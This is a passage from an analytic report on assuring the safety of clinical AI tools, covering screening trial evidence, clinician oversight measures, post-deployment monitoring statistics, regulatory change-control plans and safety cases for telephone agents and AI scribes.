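The MASAI trial in Sweden is the strongest example. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two forms of breast screening. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software first scored each mammogram for risk, then one radiologist read those with lower scores and two read those with the highest. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial* (Hernström, Josefsson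 and colleagues, 2025) reported that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 in the control group. With AI, radiologists recalled slightly more women (2.1% against 1.9%) but did 44% fewer readings.

Finding more cancers is not enough to show that screening is safe, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. Interval cancers, which come to light between screening rounds, are a better test of what the radiologists and software missed. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The uncertainty ranges from about a third fewer with AI to 18% more, so the trial is good evidence that AI did not make screening much worse, but weaker evidence that AI improved it.

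A hospital can rely on this result only if it adopts the same arrangement. Radiologists in MASAI still read every mammogram, so the trial does not support a service in which nobody reads the low-scoring ones. The trial also took place in one country with one AI product. Because its result is for the radiologists and software together, it does not show how often radiologists corrected the software, which a hospital would want to know before changing any part of the process.

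No trial of this kind exists for Paige's software. Browning and colleagues compared periods with and without it and found no significant change in the mix of diagnoses or grades. They did not randomise cases or follow patients' outcomes.

### Measures to keep the clinician independent

Hospitals and manufacturers have several ways to strengthen the control, but researchers have tested few of them against an alternative.

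| Measure | Purpose | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed display: the clinician records a diagnosis before seeing the output | Secures one opinion that the output has not influenced | Used in the reader study and at two NHS trusts, but neither study compared it with immediate display |
| An "AI button" that reveals the output | Leaves the clinician to decide when to look | In use, with no separate test |
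| Training on known failures | Helps clinicians recognise likely errors | All 11 pathologists in the NHS project had it, with no untrained group for comparison |
| Review of disagreements | Brings in a colleague or an extra test when clinician and tool differ | Changed some reports at the two trusts |
| Prompts to check the output | Interrupts automatic acceptance | Prototype only |

At the two trusts, Browning and colleagues combined delayed display with a review of disagreements in 386 cases. Pathologists changed the diagnosis or grade in 21 cases (5.4%), and local panels judged that five of these changes (1.3% of the 386 cases) could have affected the patient's care. In one, pathologists changed the diagnosis from benign tissue to low-grade cancer, and doctors began to monitor the patient.

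That case also exposed a weakness in delayed display. The pathologist had noticed the tiny area, thought it was probably benign and considered ordering an extra stain, but expected the software's output to show whether the stain was needed. Knowing the output was coming had changed the first opinion. A diagnosis recorded before the output appears can therefore differ from one made by a pathologist who has no software, and it may make the software look more useful than it is.

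Delayed display also takes a lot of time. The study's rules required a review in more than a third of cases, and the third trust gave up this phase after 11 cases because the reviews and data entry took too long. The AI button takes almost no time, but a pathologist can click it before looking at the slide.

Delayed display also does not stop a clinician from abandoning a correct answer after seeing the output. The pathologist in the reader study who withdrew the diagnosis of cancer had already recorded it. A review of disagreements would not have helped, because the pathologist and the software had both called the slide suspicious. A hospital would need another rule, such as requiring a second opinion whenever someone withdraws a diagnosis of cancer after seeing the output.

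More generally, reviewing disagreements misses errors that the tool and the clinician share, because these look like agreement. In the earlier example, both missed the cancers of 20 people. If both also correctly gave negative results to 1,000 healthy people, a colleague who rechecked a random 150 of these 1,020 negative cases would find about three of the missed cancers. Jia and colleagues propose regular audits that compare pathologists' diagnoses with the software's. Such audits should include some cases in which the two agree.

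### From a guideline to a requirement

"The pathologist makes the final decision" gives a tester nothing to measure. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) makes oversight more specific by using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats the clinician and the software as controllers. For each action either can take, analysts ask how it could be unsafe to omit it, do it wrongly, do it at the wrong time or stop it too soon. The team found 12 unsafe actions, such as accepting a diagnosis without checking the reasons for it, and 22 scenarios that could lead to them.

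From these they derived six guidelines and matched each to features of a prototype screen. For example, the screen has prompts for reflection and reminders to verify the diagnosis, to prevent both too much and too little reliance. A designer who wants to remove a reminder can look up which unsafe action it is meant to prevent.

The guidelines are still hypotheses, because no clinician has yet tested the prototype. Hagiwara and colleagues warn that clinicians may over-rely on its written summaries and that several scores on one screen may be tiring. The warning shown when different methods of explaining the model's output disagree already looks doubtful. The team counts agreement of 0.4 or less as low, but on 40 images of skin lesions, the two methods that highlight parts of the image had an average agreement of only 0.13. A warning based on them would appear for almost every patient, and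 clinicians would soon learn to ignore it.

Some of the rules are also too vague to test. One is that the clinician "must not rely too heavily" on the system, with no definition of "too heavily". The table develops this concern for an invented prostate tool.

| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Unsafe action | The pathologist accepts a negative result without searching the slide. |
| Requirement for the software | It reveals its result only after the pathologist has recorded a diagnosis. |
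| Requirement for the hospital | A second pathologist reviews every case in which a colleague withdraws a diagnosis of cancer after seeing the result. |
| Requirement for pathologist and software together | With the result on screen, pathologists find at least 70% of the cancers that the software misses. |

The figure of 70% comes from the risk the hospital will accept. If the software misses 5% of cancers and the hospital will accept at most 1.5% of cancers being missed by both the software and the pathologists, then pathologists can miss at most 30% of the cancers the software misses (0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015) and must catch the other 70%. The first two requirements are easy to check by testing the software and inspecting records. They belong under Goal 3.2 of the pattern, the claim that users can recognise when not to rely on the output, but only the third requirement shows that the claim is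 true.

The third is hard to prove. To be 95% confident that the true rate is at least 70%, the team would need pathologists to find 49 out of 60 cancers that the software had missed. If the software misses 5% of cancers, the team would need about 1,200 cancers to get 60 misses, more than most hospitals could collect in a reasonable time. The manufacturer could supply missed cases from its own tests instead. But pathologists who saw one error after another would soon become suspicious, so the team would have to mix the 60 cases into a long series of ordinary ones without revealing which they were.

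## Monitoring, model updates and withdrawal from use

The evidence for a safety case describes a tool and a hospital at the time of testing. A year later, the hospital may have a new scanner and new pathologists that the test results don't cover. Goal 3.3 of the pattern addresses this problem with the claim that the organisation can detect a decline in safety and correct or withdraw the component.

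Monitoring is often the least developed part of the safety argument. The Paige safety case leaves it to future work, and AMLAS has no stage for it. *Ethics in conversation* (Kaas, Porter and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar gap for Dora, an automated telephone assistant that 12 NHS trusts had commissioned. It found few practical frameworks to guide developers and users on good monitoring, maintenance and updating.

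### What can change after approval

Drift is a change over time in the data a model receives, or in how those data relate to the right answer. Lawrence Tallon, the chief executive of the MHRA, said of AI products, "As new data gets fed in, they learn, they adapt, they drift", according to Eastern Eye's *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up*. A locked model like Paige's doesn't learn or adapt in use, but changes in the hospital can still affect its error rate.

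| What changes | Example | What loses support |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | The hospital starts taking referrals from a clinic that sees younger men. | The context that defines the patients, and Goal 2.2 on the data |
| Equipment | The laboratory replaces a scanner or changes its stain. | The manufacturer's assumption about images, and Goal 3.1 on local hazards |
| Clinical practice | A new guideline moves the boundary between surveillance and treatment. | Goal 2.1 on requirements, because a harmless grading error may now change a patient's treatment |
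| Software version | The manufacturer retrains the model. | The context that names the version, and Goal 2.3 on test results |
| Staff behaviour | Pathologists order fewer extra stains when the tool finds nothing. | Goal 3.2 on users |

If the manufacturer repeated its original test, only a new software version would change the results. The hospital has to notice the other four changes itself, and the people who make them may never have read the safety case. For example, a laboratory manager who orders a scanner has no obvious reason to think of the AI tool. One simple remedy is to add a question to the purchase form about whether any AI tool uses the equipment's output.

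### A monitoring argument

Jia and colleagues propose collecting data on each hazard and its consequences, including the software's outputs, the pathologists' final decisions and their reasons for disagreeing. The hospital would use the findings to update its hazard log, add risk controls and improve training. Four claims could turn this into an argument under Goal 3.3:

- **Goal 3.3.1.** The hospital measures every hazard often enough to notice a harmful change.
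- **Goal 3.3.2.** It compares the tool's output with a diagnosis that the tool did not influence.
- **Goal 3.3.3.** A named person reviews each measure and acts when it reaches a threshold set in advance.
- **Goal 3.3.4.** The hospital can switch the tool off and continue to care for patients.

The next table fills in the first three for an invented hospital that uses a prostate tool and confirms 20 cancers a month. The thresholds are illustrative.

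| Hazard | Measure | How the hospital learns the right answer | Reviewer | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cancer | Confirmed cancers without a flag | Final reports, later biopsies and blind rereading of some negative cases | Lead pathologist | 13 misses in 150 cancers |
| False alarm | Benign cases with a flag | Final reports, with extra stains where needed | Lead pathologist | Over 25% for two months running |
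| Incomplete tissue map | Cancer left out of the map on 30 sampled slides a month | A pathologist outlines the cancer before seeing the map | Lead pathologist | More than 3 slides |
| Different grade | Differences that would alter treatment | A second specialist grades the slide without seeing either grade | Grading panel | Over 5% of cancers in a quarter |
| Wrong patient's result | Mismatches in weekly test cases, and staff reports | The hospital knows whose slides it sent | Clinical safety officer | 1 case |
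| Late output | Cases with no result when the pathologist opens them | System log | IT manager | Over 5% in a week |

The third column is the hardest to fill. A final report is available within days, but its author has usually seen the tool's output. Later biopsies are more independent but can take months or years, and patients with a negative result may never have one. Blind rereading is the best compromise, although it takes pathologists' time.

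Routine data can also measure something other than safety. Kaas and colleagues cite a review of 1,015 consecutive Dora calls, in which 742 patients answered and completed the call and 445 of them (60%) no longer needed an appointment with a clinician. Those figures measure the reduction in appointments, but monitoring safety would also require knowing how many of the 445 had a problem that Dora missed and what happened to the 273 patients who did not complete a call.

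The Coalition for Health AI's *Assurance Reporting Checklist (ARC) for Trustworthy Health AI* (2024) separates the reporter, who gathers the evidence, from the reviewer, who judges it. Both repeat the checklist at intervals after full deployment, update the summary of risks and record which version of the model each review covers. The separation is sensible because the person who championed a tool may be slow to notice its failures. But the checklist uses yes-or-no questions and lets the organisation choose the interval, so a hospital could truthfully answer that it monitors the tool while checking too few cases to detect a problem.

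Thresholds also need a clinical reason. The MHRA tests AI devices with manufacturers and NHS teams in a programme called AI Airlock. Its June 2026 report on seven case studies advised basing performance thresholds on clinically meaningful outcomes, not statistical significance alone, according to BioSpace's *The Regulation Of New Medical Tech Is Becoming A Lifelong Process*. A trivial change can be statistically significant in a large hospital group, while a clinically important change may not reach significance in a small hospital.

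### How long it takes to notice a decline

Suppose the tool's sensitivity falls from 95% to 90%, which doubles the number of cancers it misses. The hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall (the power of the test) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. Because it is looking only for a decline, the test is one-sided. The usual approximation for the number of confirmed cancers it needs is:

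*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.95 × 0.05) + 0.842 × √(0.90 × 0.10)) / (0.95 − 0.90)]² ≈ 149.3

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution values for the 5% false-alarm rate and the 80% power. The hospital needs data on about 150 cancers, which takes seven to eight months at 20 a month. By then the tool will have missed about 15 cancers, compared with seven or eight at its old sensitivity. Pathologists may have caught many of the additional missed cancers.

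The number of misses must be a whole number, so the closest practical rule is to act when there are 13 or more misses in 150 cancers. This rule has an exactly calculated false-alarm rate of about 4% and power of about 75%.

| Sensitivity falls from 95% to | Cancers needed | Time at 20 cancers a month |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | About 820 | Nearly three and a half years |
| 90% | About 150 | Seven to eight months |
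| 85% | About 45 | Just over two months |

These times apply if the hospital learns the right diagnosis immediately and the fall happens at the start of the count. If it happens halfway through, the earlier good results will partly hide it. A running score reduces this problem. The hospital adds points for each cancer the tool misses, subtracts fewer for each one it finds, never lets the total go below zero and acts when the total exceeds a limit. To detect a fall from 95% to 90%, a miss should add about 13 times as many points as a detection subtracts.

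Changes within one group of patients are even harder to detect. If a group accounts for a tenth of the cancers, the hospital sees two a month from that group and needs more than six years to detect the same fall. Jia and colleagues suggest that nationwide surveillance may be necessary. Ten similar hospitals could collect 150 cancers in about three weeks, which would quickly expose a fault in a new version of the software. Pooling would help less with a fault in one laboratory, because results from the other nine would dilute it, so each hospital still needs its own count.

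### Why changes in the input are only a warning

A hospital can examine the model's inputs without waiting for a diagnosis. Software can compare the colour and sharpness of today's slides with those in the validation study and detect a faulty batch of stain the same day. It can also track patients' ages or the share of slides that the tool flags. There are far more slides than cancers, so a change usually shows up in these measures first.

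But a change in the input may do no harm. For example, a new type of scanner made the retinal system far less accurate, while scanners had only a limited effect on another prostate model. No one could have known from the images alone which case they were facing. A rise in the share of flagged slides is also ambiguous, since it could mean more false alarms or more patients with cancer.

Harm can also occur with no change in the input images, for example if the hospital's software starts attaching results to the wrong patients or pathologists stop searching unflagged slides. An input alarm should start an investigation, such as a blind reading of 50 recent cases. If the alarm follows a change of scanner that the safety case doesn't cover, the hospital should stop using the tool on those images without waiting for proof of harm, because it no longer has an argument that the tool is safe for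 them.

### Reporting incidents and switching the tool off

Some faults are too rare to show up in a monthly measure, so the hospital will hear of them only if staff report them. Pathologists may not report an error they catch, because it did not harm the patient, but a tired colleague could miss the same error. A useful report includes the software version, the image, the output on the screen, the clinician's decision and the final diagnosis. Without the version and the image, the manufacturer may be unable to reproduce the fault.

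The number of reports is a poor measure of safety because it depends on how willing staff are to report. A rise in reports could mean that the tool has become less safe or that staff have been better briefed on reporting. The hospital should examine each report for its cause and estimate error rates from the planned samples.

The hospital should suspend the tool after even a single report of a result attached to the wrong patient, and then investigate, because such an error suggests a software fault that may be affecting other patients. The hospital has more time to respond when false alarms rise slowly. It could first warn pathologists, then restrict the tool to slides from the unaffected scanner, and suspend it if neither step works.

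The safety case should name who can suspend the tool at any hour without the manufacturer's agreement. That person also has to deal with results already in the system. Hiding the AI button protects later patients, but cases that pathologists reported while the tool was faulty may need a second reading, so the records must show which cases the tool processed and when.

At the hospital in the Paige study, pathologists go back to reporting without AI, and their training covers this. Other services may no longer be able to go back. In the Swedish MASAI trial, AI-supported screening needed 44% fewer mammogram readings than double reading. A service that had reduced its staff to match would need about 79% more readings to return to double reading (1 / 0.56 ≈ 1.79). It could keep enough radiologists in reserve, arrange help from another hospital or decide in advance which women can safely wait.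 Without a workable plan, Goal 3.3.4 is not met, and managers will be tempted to keep using a tool they have doubts about.

A suspension can end when the hospital has found the cause, corrected it and repeated the tests that the fault called into question. If it cannot do this within an agreed time, it should withdraw the tool and tell the manufacturer why, since other hospitals may have the same fault.

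### Approving changes in advance

In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Each retraining of a model may require one. Under a law from December 2022, a manufacturer can instead submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without applying again. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). A plan has three parts, illustrated here with an invented prostate tool.

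| Part of the plan | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | A limited list of specific changes | The tool will accept images from one more scanner model. |
| Modification protocol | Methods for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the update, with pass marks set in advance | The manufacturer retrains the model with the new images, then tests it on new patients. |
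| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and the controls | Retraining could reduce accuracy on the old scanners, so the test includes images from them too. |

Planned changes must stay within the device's intended use. A manufacturer could plan to improve accuracy or support another scanner, but it could not use a plan to change the device from a second reader to the only reader. The FDA will consider plans for models that update themselves, and suggests that manufacturers limit how far those updates can go. It will also consider updates that differ between hospitals. A hospital with its own variant would have to name it in its safety case, and another hospital's results would be weaker evidence for that variant.

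The FDA wants manufacturers to compare each new version with both the original and the previous one, because small declines can add up over repeated updates. If each version were allowed to be one percentage point less sensitive than the last, five updates could lower a tool's sensitivity from 95% to 90% without any version failing the comparison with its predecessor. A comparison with the original would expose the decline.

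If a new version fails its test and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, the manufacturer must record the result and not release the change. It may test again if it shows that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan. Retesting is reasonable if, for example, a file was corrupted, but a manufacturer could also keep finding excuses to retest until a version passed by luck. A reviewer should therefore ask for the results of every attempt. A manufacturer that departs from its plan will probably need a new application and may face legal action.

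The labelling should state that the device has a predetermined change control plan and that updates may change its performance. As the manufacturer makes changes, it should describe them and the device's current performance. The FDA also expects the manufacturer to monitor safety as updates reach users. But the agency authorises the plan for the product in general, so each hospital still has to decide whether a new version is safe in its own laboratory.

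*FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (Mondaq, 2026) describes an August 2026 discussion paper in which the FDA raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before it approves generative AI devices, in return for more monitoring afterwards. The arithmetic above is a reason for caution, because a hospital may take months to detect even a doubling of missed cancers.

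### Updates in the UK and the EU

The UK is moving towards a similar system but did not have one by late 2026. Mills & Reeve's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) reports that in September the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare made 44 recommendations, including wider use of predetermined change control plans. The Commission also recommended staged authorisation, in which hospitals first use a new product under close supervision while the manufacturer gathers more evidence. Eastern Eye reports that regulators could remove approval from products that stop working effectively and penalise developers whose products fall below the required standards.

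The government accepted all the recommendations on 6 October 2026, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026). Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) says this did not immediately change the law. For now, if a device needed a certificate from an approved body, that body generally has to review any significant change to the device before the change is released.

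In May, the MHRA (2026) published separate draft regulations that would make unique device identifiers compulsory. The identifiers would help hospitals and manufacturers trace a device throughout its life, but a hospital would still need its own record of thresholds and settings.

According to BioSpace, the AI Airlock report concluded that regulators cannot judge how much a change matters from its type alone, which is a warning for anyone drafting a list of permitted changes. For example, the same threshold change could be trivial in a tool that sorts a pathologist's worklist but dangerous in one that decides which slides nobody will read.

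EU device law requires a notified body to approve changes to a device it has certified if they could affect safety or performance. Under the AI Act, a change to a high-risk system that continues to learn after sale does not count as a substantial modification if the provider specified the change in advance and included it in the first conformity assessment. The change may still need approval under device law. The Act also requires deployers to suspend use of a high-risk system and inform the provider and the authorities if they have reason to think it presents a risk. For AI in medical devices, these duties apply from August 2028.

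### What to redo after an update

Jia and colleagues note that an updated algorithm needs a new review and that clinicians have to learn how its behaviour and errors have changed. The pattern shows which parts of the argument to reopen after an update. The table is for a model that the manufacturer has retrained for the same intended use.

| Part of the argument | What has to be redone |
|---|---|
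| Goal 1, context | Change the version number and settings. Check that the patients, users and role in decisions are the same. |
| Goal 2.1, requirements | Keep the limits, and look for new ways in which the model could fail. |
| Goal 2.2, data | Justify the new training data and confirm that none of the test patients are in them. |
| Goal 2.3, test results | Repeat the full test, including the results for subgroups, and compare the new version with the original and the last one. |
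| Goal 3.1, local hazards | Repeat the hospital's own test and the check that results reach the right patients. |
| Goal 3.2, users | Tell users how the errors have changed, and test again whether they catch them. |
| Goal 3.3, monitoring | Start a new count, and keep the previous version available in case the hospital has to go back to it. |

A smaller change needs less work. If the manufacturer only corrects the wording of an error message, it can reuse the model's test results once it has shown that the model and its settings have not changed. The hospital would still check that users understand the new message.

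The work on Goal 3.2 is still needed when a new version has better average results. Suppose the old version missed 50 of 1,000 cancers and the new one misses 40, but 25 of those 40 are cancers the old version would have found. Sensitivity has improved from 95% to 96%, but most of the remaining errors are of a kind that pathologists have not learned to expect. The hospital can discover this before the switch by running the new version on current cases, with its output hidden from the reporting pathologist, and studying the cases where the two versions differ.

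Frequent updates also make monitoring weaker. If the manufacturer releases a version every three months, the invented hospital confirms only 60 cancers per version. With the same limit on false alarms, it has about a 40% chance of detecting a fall from 95% to 90% before the next version replaces that one. The manufacturer could release fewer versions or pool results from many hospitals. Otherwise, the safety case has to rely mainly on the tests before each release.

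## Language models and conversational agents in the same pattern

More clinical products now produce free text, which is harder to mark right or wrong than a flag on a slide or a dose of a drug. Conversational agents talk to patients, and AI scribes draft clinical notes from the audio of a consultation. Many are built on a large language model, a general-purpose model that is trained on huge amounts of text and usually comes from another company. The pattern still applies, but some of the evidence it requires is difficult or impossible for a hospital to get.

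### A telephone agent with a narrow task

The most detailed clinical example concerns an older kind of agent. In *Safety Assurance for Patient-Facing Clinical Conversational Agents (CAs)*, Aftab (2025) built a safety case for "Hinata", a pseudonym for a system that telephones NHS patients after cataract surgery. The system asks about five symptoms, including severe pain and flashing lights, which can be signs of an infection or a detached retina. It then decides whether the patient needs a hospital review.

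Hinata works in four stages, and Aftab's taxonomy groups software failures by stage. The first three examples below come from earlier research on other assistants.

| Stage | What it does | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Turns speech into text | "Benazepril", a blood pressure drug, becomes "Benadryl", an allergy drug. |
| Understanding | Matches the text to one of a fixed list of meanings, called intents | A caller says her husband is losing consciousness, and the agent asks for his name. |
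| Decision | Chooses the next step | The agent recommends a decongestant to someone who has just named a drug it may interact with. |
| Response | Puts the chosen step into words | The wording is ambiguous, so the patient misunderstands the advice. |

The taxonomy also covers hardware faults, such as a faulty microphone. It treats a strong accent or a noisy room as a cause of failure rather than a failure in itself, so the system is expected to handle them. Software that recognises accented speech in a quiet room may not recognise it next to a busy road, so testers need to try both conditions together.

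Aftab used SHARD to search for hazards, then rated them with Hinata's developers and clinicians on an NHS matrix that multiplies severity by likelihood, each on a scale of 1 to 5. Failure to refer a patient who needs a review, late referral and mistaken identity each scored 8 (severity 4, likelihood 2), which the matrix classes as undesirable. A needless referral scored 4, which is acceptable.

The likelihood ratings are open to question. Aftab describes the ratings in the thesis as applying before any controls, but the group judged missed referrals unlikely because Hinata reads symptoms back to the patient and people review some of its calls. The safety requirements then include the same controls. The group therefore assumed the controls were effective before anyone had shown that they worked.

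The requirements have several layers. For missed referrals, they include the following.

| Layer | Requirement |
|---|---|
| System | The agent lets patients confirm or correct what it has understood, and uses a fallback when the model's confidence is too low. |
| Model | Recall (another name for sensitivity) is at least 90% for critical intents. The model detects statements outside its task with at least 90% accuracy. |
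| Data | Each symptom has at least 20 different training sentences. The developers retrain the model every quarter, or sooner if live accuracy falls by more than 3%. |

The 90% figures are pass marks that Aftab and stakeholders agreed on, not measured results. A model could reach them and still misinterpret one in ten statements of a critical symptom, so patient safety depends on the later controls. Suppose 1,000 patients mention such a symptom and the model misses 100 of them. If 80 patients correct the mistake when Hinata reads its summary back, 20 errors remain. Reviewers check calls in which the model was uncertain, plus a routine sample. If the model was confident in 15 of the 20 and the sample covers one call in ten, reviewers can expect to see only one or two of those 15.

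### Checking the argument for the telephone agent

Aftab's top-level goal is that the agent is acceptably safe for follow-up after surgery within a defined clinical pathway. The argument divides this goal by hazard, then divides the hazard of missed referrals by the four stages. This makes maintenance easier, because a new speech recogniser mainly affects one part of the argument. But the division assumes that the stages are functionally independent, and according to the taxonomy, one misheard word can cause errors in every later stage. The hazard log also lists a human supervisor's wrong input as a cause of missed referrals, but none of the four stages covers the supervisor.

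The evidence for the model has gaps too. Its recall figure comes from cross-validation, in which developers repeatedly train on most of their data and test on the rest. This is a reasonable internal test, but it doesn't replace the separate verification data that AMLAS requires. The requirement and the argument are also worded differently. The requirement is 90% *accuracy* in detecting statements outside the model's task, but the goal in the diagram is that the model identifies them with 90% *confidence*. A model can be highly confident and wrong, a danger Aftab discusses at length elsewhere in the thesis.

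Aftab handles that danger more openly in the safety case for a prototype that calculates insulin doses for women with diabetes in pregnancy. If a woman enters her weight as 154, meaning pounds, and the prototype takes it as kilograms, it will calculate her dose for more than twice her real weight. The agent is required to ask for kilograms and confirm the value, but a confident misreading could still pass these checks. Aftab therefore includes a goal that the model manages its own uncertainty. Nobody has built the mechanism for this, so Aftab marks the goal as undeveloped in the diagram, where a hospital would see what is missing.

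Kaas and colleagues cite early results on the accuracy of another telephone agent, Dora, which also follows up cataract patients. Compared with an ophthalmologist who had not seen its recommendations, Dora had a sensitivity of 94% (95% confidence interval 85% to 98%) and a specificity of 86% (80% to 92%). If 100 of every 1,000 patients needed a clinician, Dora would miss about six of them (two to 15, given the confidence interval) and refer about 126 others needlessly.

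These figures are more useful for a safety case than a model's recall on individual sentences, because they evaluate the recommendation at the end of a whole call. But they were still unpublished in 2023, and they measure agreement with a specialist, not whether patients kept their sight.

### A case for ethics instead of safety

Kaas and colleagues wrote a different kind of assurance case for Dora, with the top-level goal that its use is ethically acceptable, which they define as nobody affected being able to reasonably object to it. The argument covers benefit, harm, human autonomy and justice, with transparency supporting them. The team records the benefits, remaining risks and limits on autonomy for each affected group, then asks whether these are distributed fairly across the groups.

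Safety falls mainly under the part about harm, so a safe system could still fail the ethical test. For example, an agent might miss very few complications overall, but most of the ones it misses could be in patients with poor hearing, who also find the calls least convenient. The team's discussions identified risks to the autonomy of frontline clinicians, which a hazard log limited to patient harm would leave out. But the ethical goal can't replace Goal 1, because a risk that is fairly shared may still be too high.

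The published results are interim and come from four workshops among the paper's authors, who work at the University of York and at Ufonia, Dora's developer. Supporting a claim about what patients could reasonably object to requires input from patients, and the team was planning workshops with a wider range of people. In a separate study, 170 patients with an average age of 76 gave Dora a median score of 9 out of 10 when asked about recommending it. That is good evidence that they liked the calls, but it doesn't show that the calls were safe, because a patient could like a call in which Dora missed a symptom.

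### Where a third-party model fits

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* places an ethics argument of this kind above the safety arguments. One module below it covers the wider system, and others cover models, with one form for models trained for a single purpose and another for general-purpose models. An optional link joins the two forms when a specific product relies on a general-purpose model.

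An AI scribe would use all of these modules. The general-purpose argument covers the language model. The scribe's manufacturer adds instructions (the prompt), a note template and perhaps reference documents, and has to argue that the result is good enough for clinical notes. The hospital argues that its staff and record system keep the remaining risks acceptable. The general-purpose argument would become a new branch under Goal 2 of the pattern.

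This clarifies who is responsible for what, but the new branch may contain little that helps a hospital. Safety arguments for general-purpose models have concentrated on dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon. The BIG paper gives the example of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic that British and American government institutes tested before its release. The institutes examined its abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development, and how well its safeguards resisted misuse. These tests don't measure how often a model leaves an allergy out of a clinical note. The BIG paper's clinical example is the sepsis dosing model from York, so the paper doesn't show how a safety argument for a language model would support a claim about patients.

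Goal 2.2, on data, is also difficult to support. A scribe's manufacturer can't show that training data are relevant and accurate if the supplier keeps them secret. It can do so only for data it controls, such as the examples it used to adapt the model. The argument then has to rely more on test results, but secrecy weakens those too, because the manufacturer can't check whether the model has already seen the test cases. Published case reports are therefore poor test cases. Private recordings of consultations that took place after the model's training are much safer.

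The component's boundary should include the prompt, template and settings as well as the model, and the version in Goal 1 should identify each of them. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that prompts, retrieved documents, connected tools and users' workflows all affect how a model behaves. Two hospitals could use the same language model with different note templates and get different errors.

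### When users go beyond the intended use

Hinata can recognise a statement that matches none of its intents and fall back to a safe response, whereas a language model will try to answer almost anything. A doctor might ask an AI scribe to suggest a diagnosis, or a patient might mention chest pain in a call about an eye operation. Goal 1 covers only the stated use, so it could be true of a product that handles both situations badly.

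The system module of the BIG argument has separate branches for safety inside and outside the intended operating context. An author could do the same in the pattern by listing foreseeable uses outside the intended one and adding a goal for how the product responds to them.

Lee and colleagues usefully distinguish limits imposed by the design from limits that come from the model. A manufacturer could leave the chat box out of its scribe so that nobody can type a question, or keep the box and rely on the model to refuse requests for a diagnosis. An inspector can confirm in a minute that there is no chat box, but a refusal needs testing with many phrasings and may not carry over to the next version of the model.

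An agent that talks to patients can't avoid the problem so easily. Aftab describes a therapy bot that lets users describe suicidal thoughts but isn't equipped to respond to them. Aftab recommends either restricting what users can enter or detecting such statements and escalating them. When a telephone agent escalates a call, somebody has to be available to take it, which is the hospital's responsibility under Goal 3.1.

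### Omissions and fabrications in a clinical note

The SHARD guidewords work for free text with little change. The table applies them to an invented AI scribe.

| Guideword | Hazard | Chance that the clinician notices |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The note leaves out a penicillin allergy that the patient mentioned. | Poor, because nothing on the page looks wrong |
| Commission | The note describes an examination that never took place. | Better, if the clinician reads every line |
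| Incorrect | A dose of 5 mg becomes 50 mg. | Depends on whether the dose looks unusual |
| Late | The draft arrives after several more consultations. | Poor, because the clinician's memory has faded |

The control "the clinician checks the note" will therefore catch some of these errors much more often than others. The hospital should measure how often clinicians catch each type, as it would for a pathologist, by planting known errors in realistic drafts. Automation bias is also a concern, especially for a tool that people buy to save time.

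A scribe's error rate can look very different depending on whether the manufacturer counts errors per fact or per note. Suppose a scribe gets 99% of individual facts right and a typical note contains 40 facts. If the errors are independent, about a third of the notes will contain at least one (1 − 0.99^40 ≈ 0.33). Most of these errors may be harmless, so neither figure shows how safe the scribe is. A better requirement would limit one kind of serious error, for example by requiring that a stated drug allergy be missing from fewer than 0.5% of the notes where one should appear.

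To show this with 95% confidence, the manufacturer would need about 600 consultations in which patients mention an allergy, with no omissions. If patients mention an allergy in one in ten consultations, the manufacturer would have to record about 6,000. Actors could supply the rare cases more cheaply, but they tend to speak clearly and in turn, which worried patients and their relatives may not do.

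In England, a scribe is health IT, so the two NHS standards apply, but neither prescribes an acceptable rate of omissions.

### Different answers to the same question

Language models usually choose each word partly at random from the likely candidates, so an AI scribe can write two different notes from the same recording. One note might include an allergy that the other leaves out.

A single test of each consultation can easily miss an error of this kind. If the scribe omits the allergy in one out of 20 attempts at a particular recording, a single attempt has a 95% chance of including it. Ten attempts would reveal the omission about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95^10), and 59 would be needed for a 95% chance of seeing it. Repeated attempts measure how much the output varies for one patient, so they don't replace testing on a wide range of patients.

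A manufacturer can reduce the variation by making the model always choose its most likely word. This makes faults easier to reproduce, but if the resulting note omits the allergy, the scribe will omit it every time. Small changes in the input can also alter the output, so Lee and colleagues recommend testing whether a model stays consistent when the tester rephrases a question. For a scribe, the tester could have two people read the same script, or add background noise. Consistency should support a claim about accuracy rather than replace it, because a consistent answer can still be wrong.

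### Claims without an agreed correct answer

Two good doctors would write different notes about the same consultation, and neither note would be the only correct one. Lee and colleagues have a pattern for such cases. Whoever writes the assurance case claims that the new system is at least as safe as an accepted comparator, chooses several measures, and sets a margin for how much worse the system may be on each. This adapts the comparison with present care to situations where nobody can simply count wrong answers.

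Lee and colleagues take their worked example from government purchasing. Two people normally score each bid for a contract, and the new process replaces one of them with GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. On 200 synthetic bids, inconsistency between the reviewers averaged 3.0% for two humans and 2.8% for a human with GPT-4o. They conclude that the new process is no worse.

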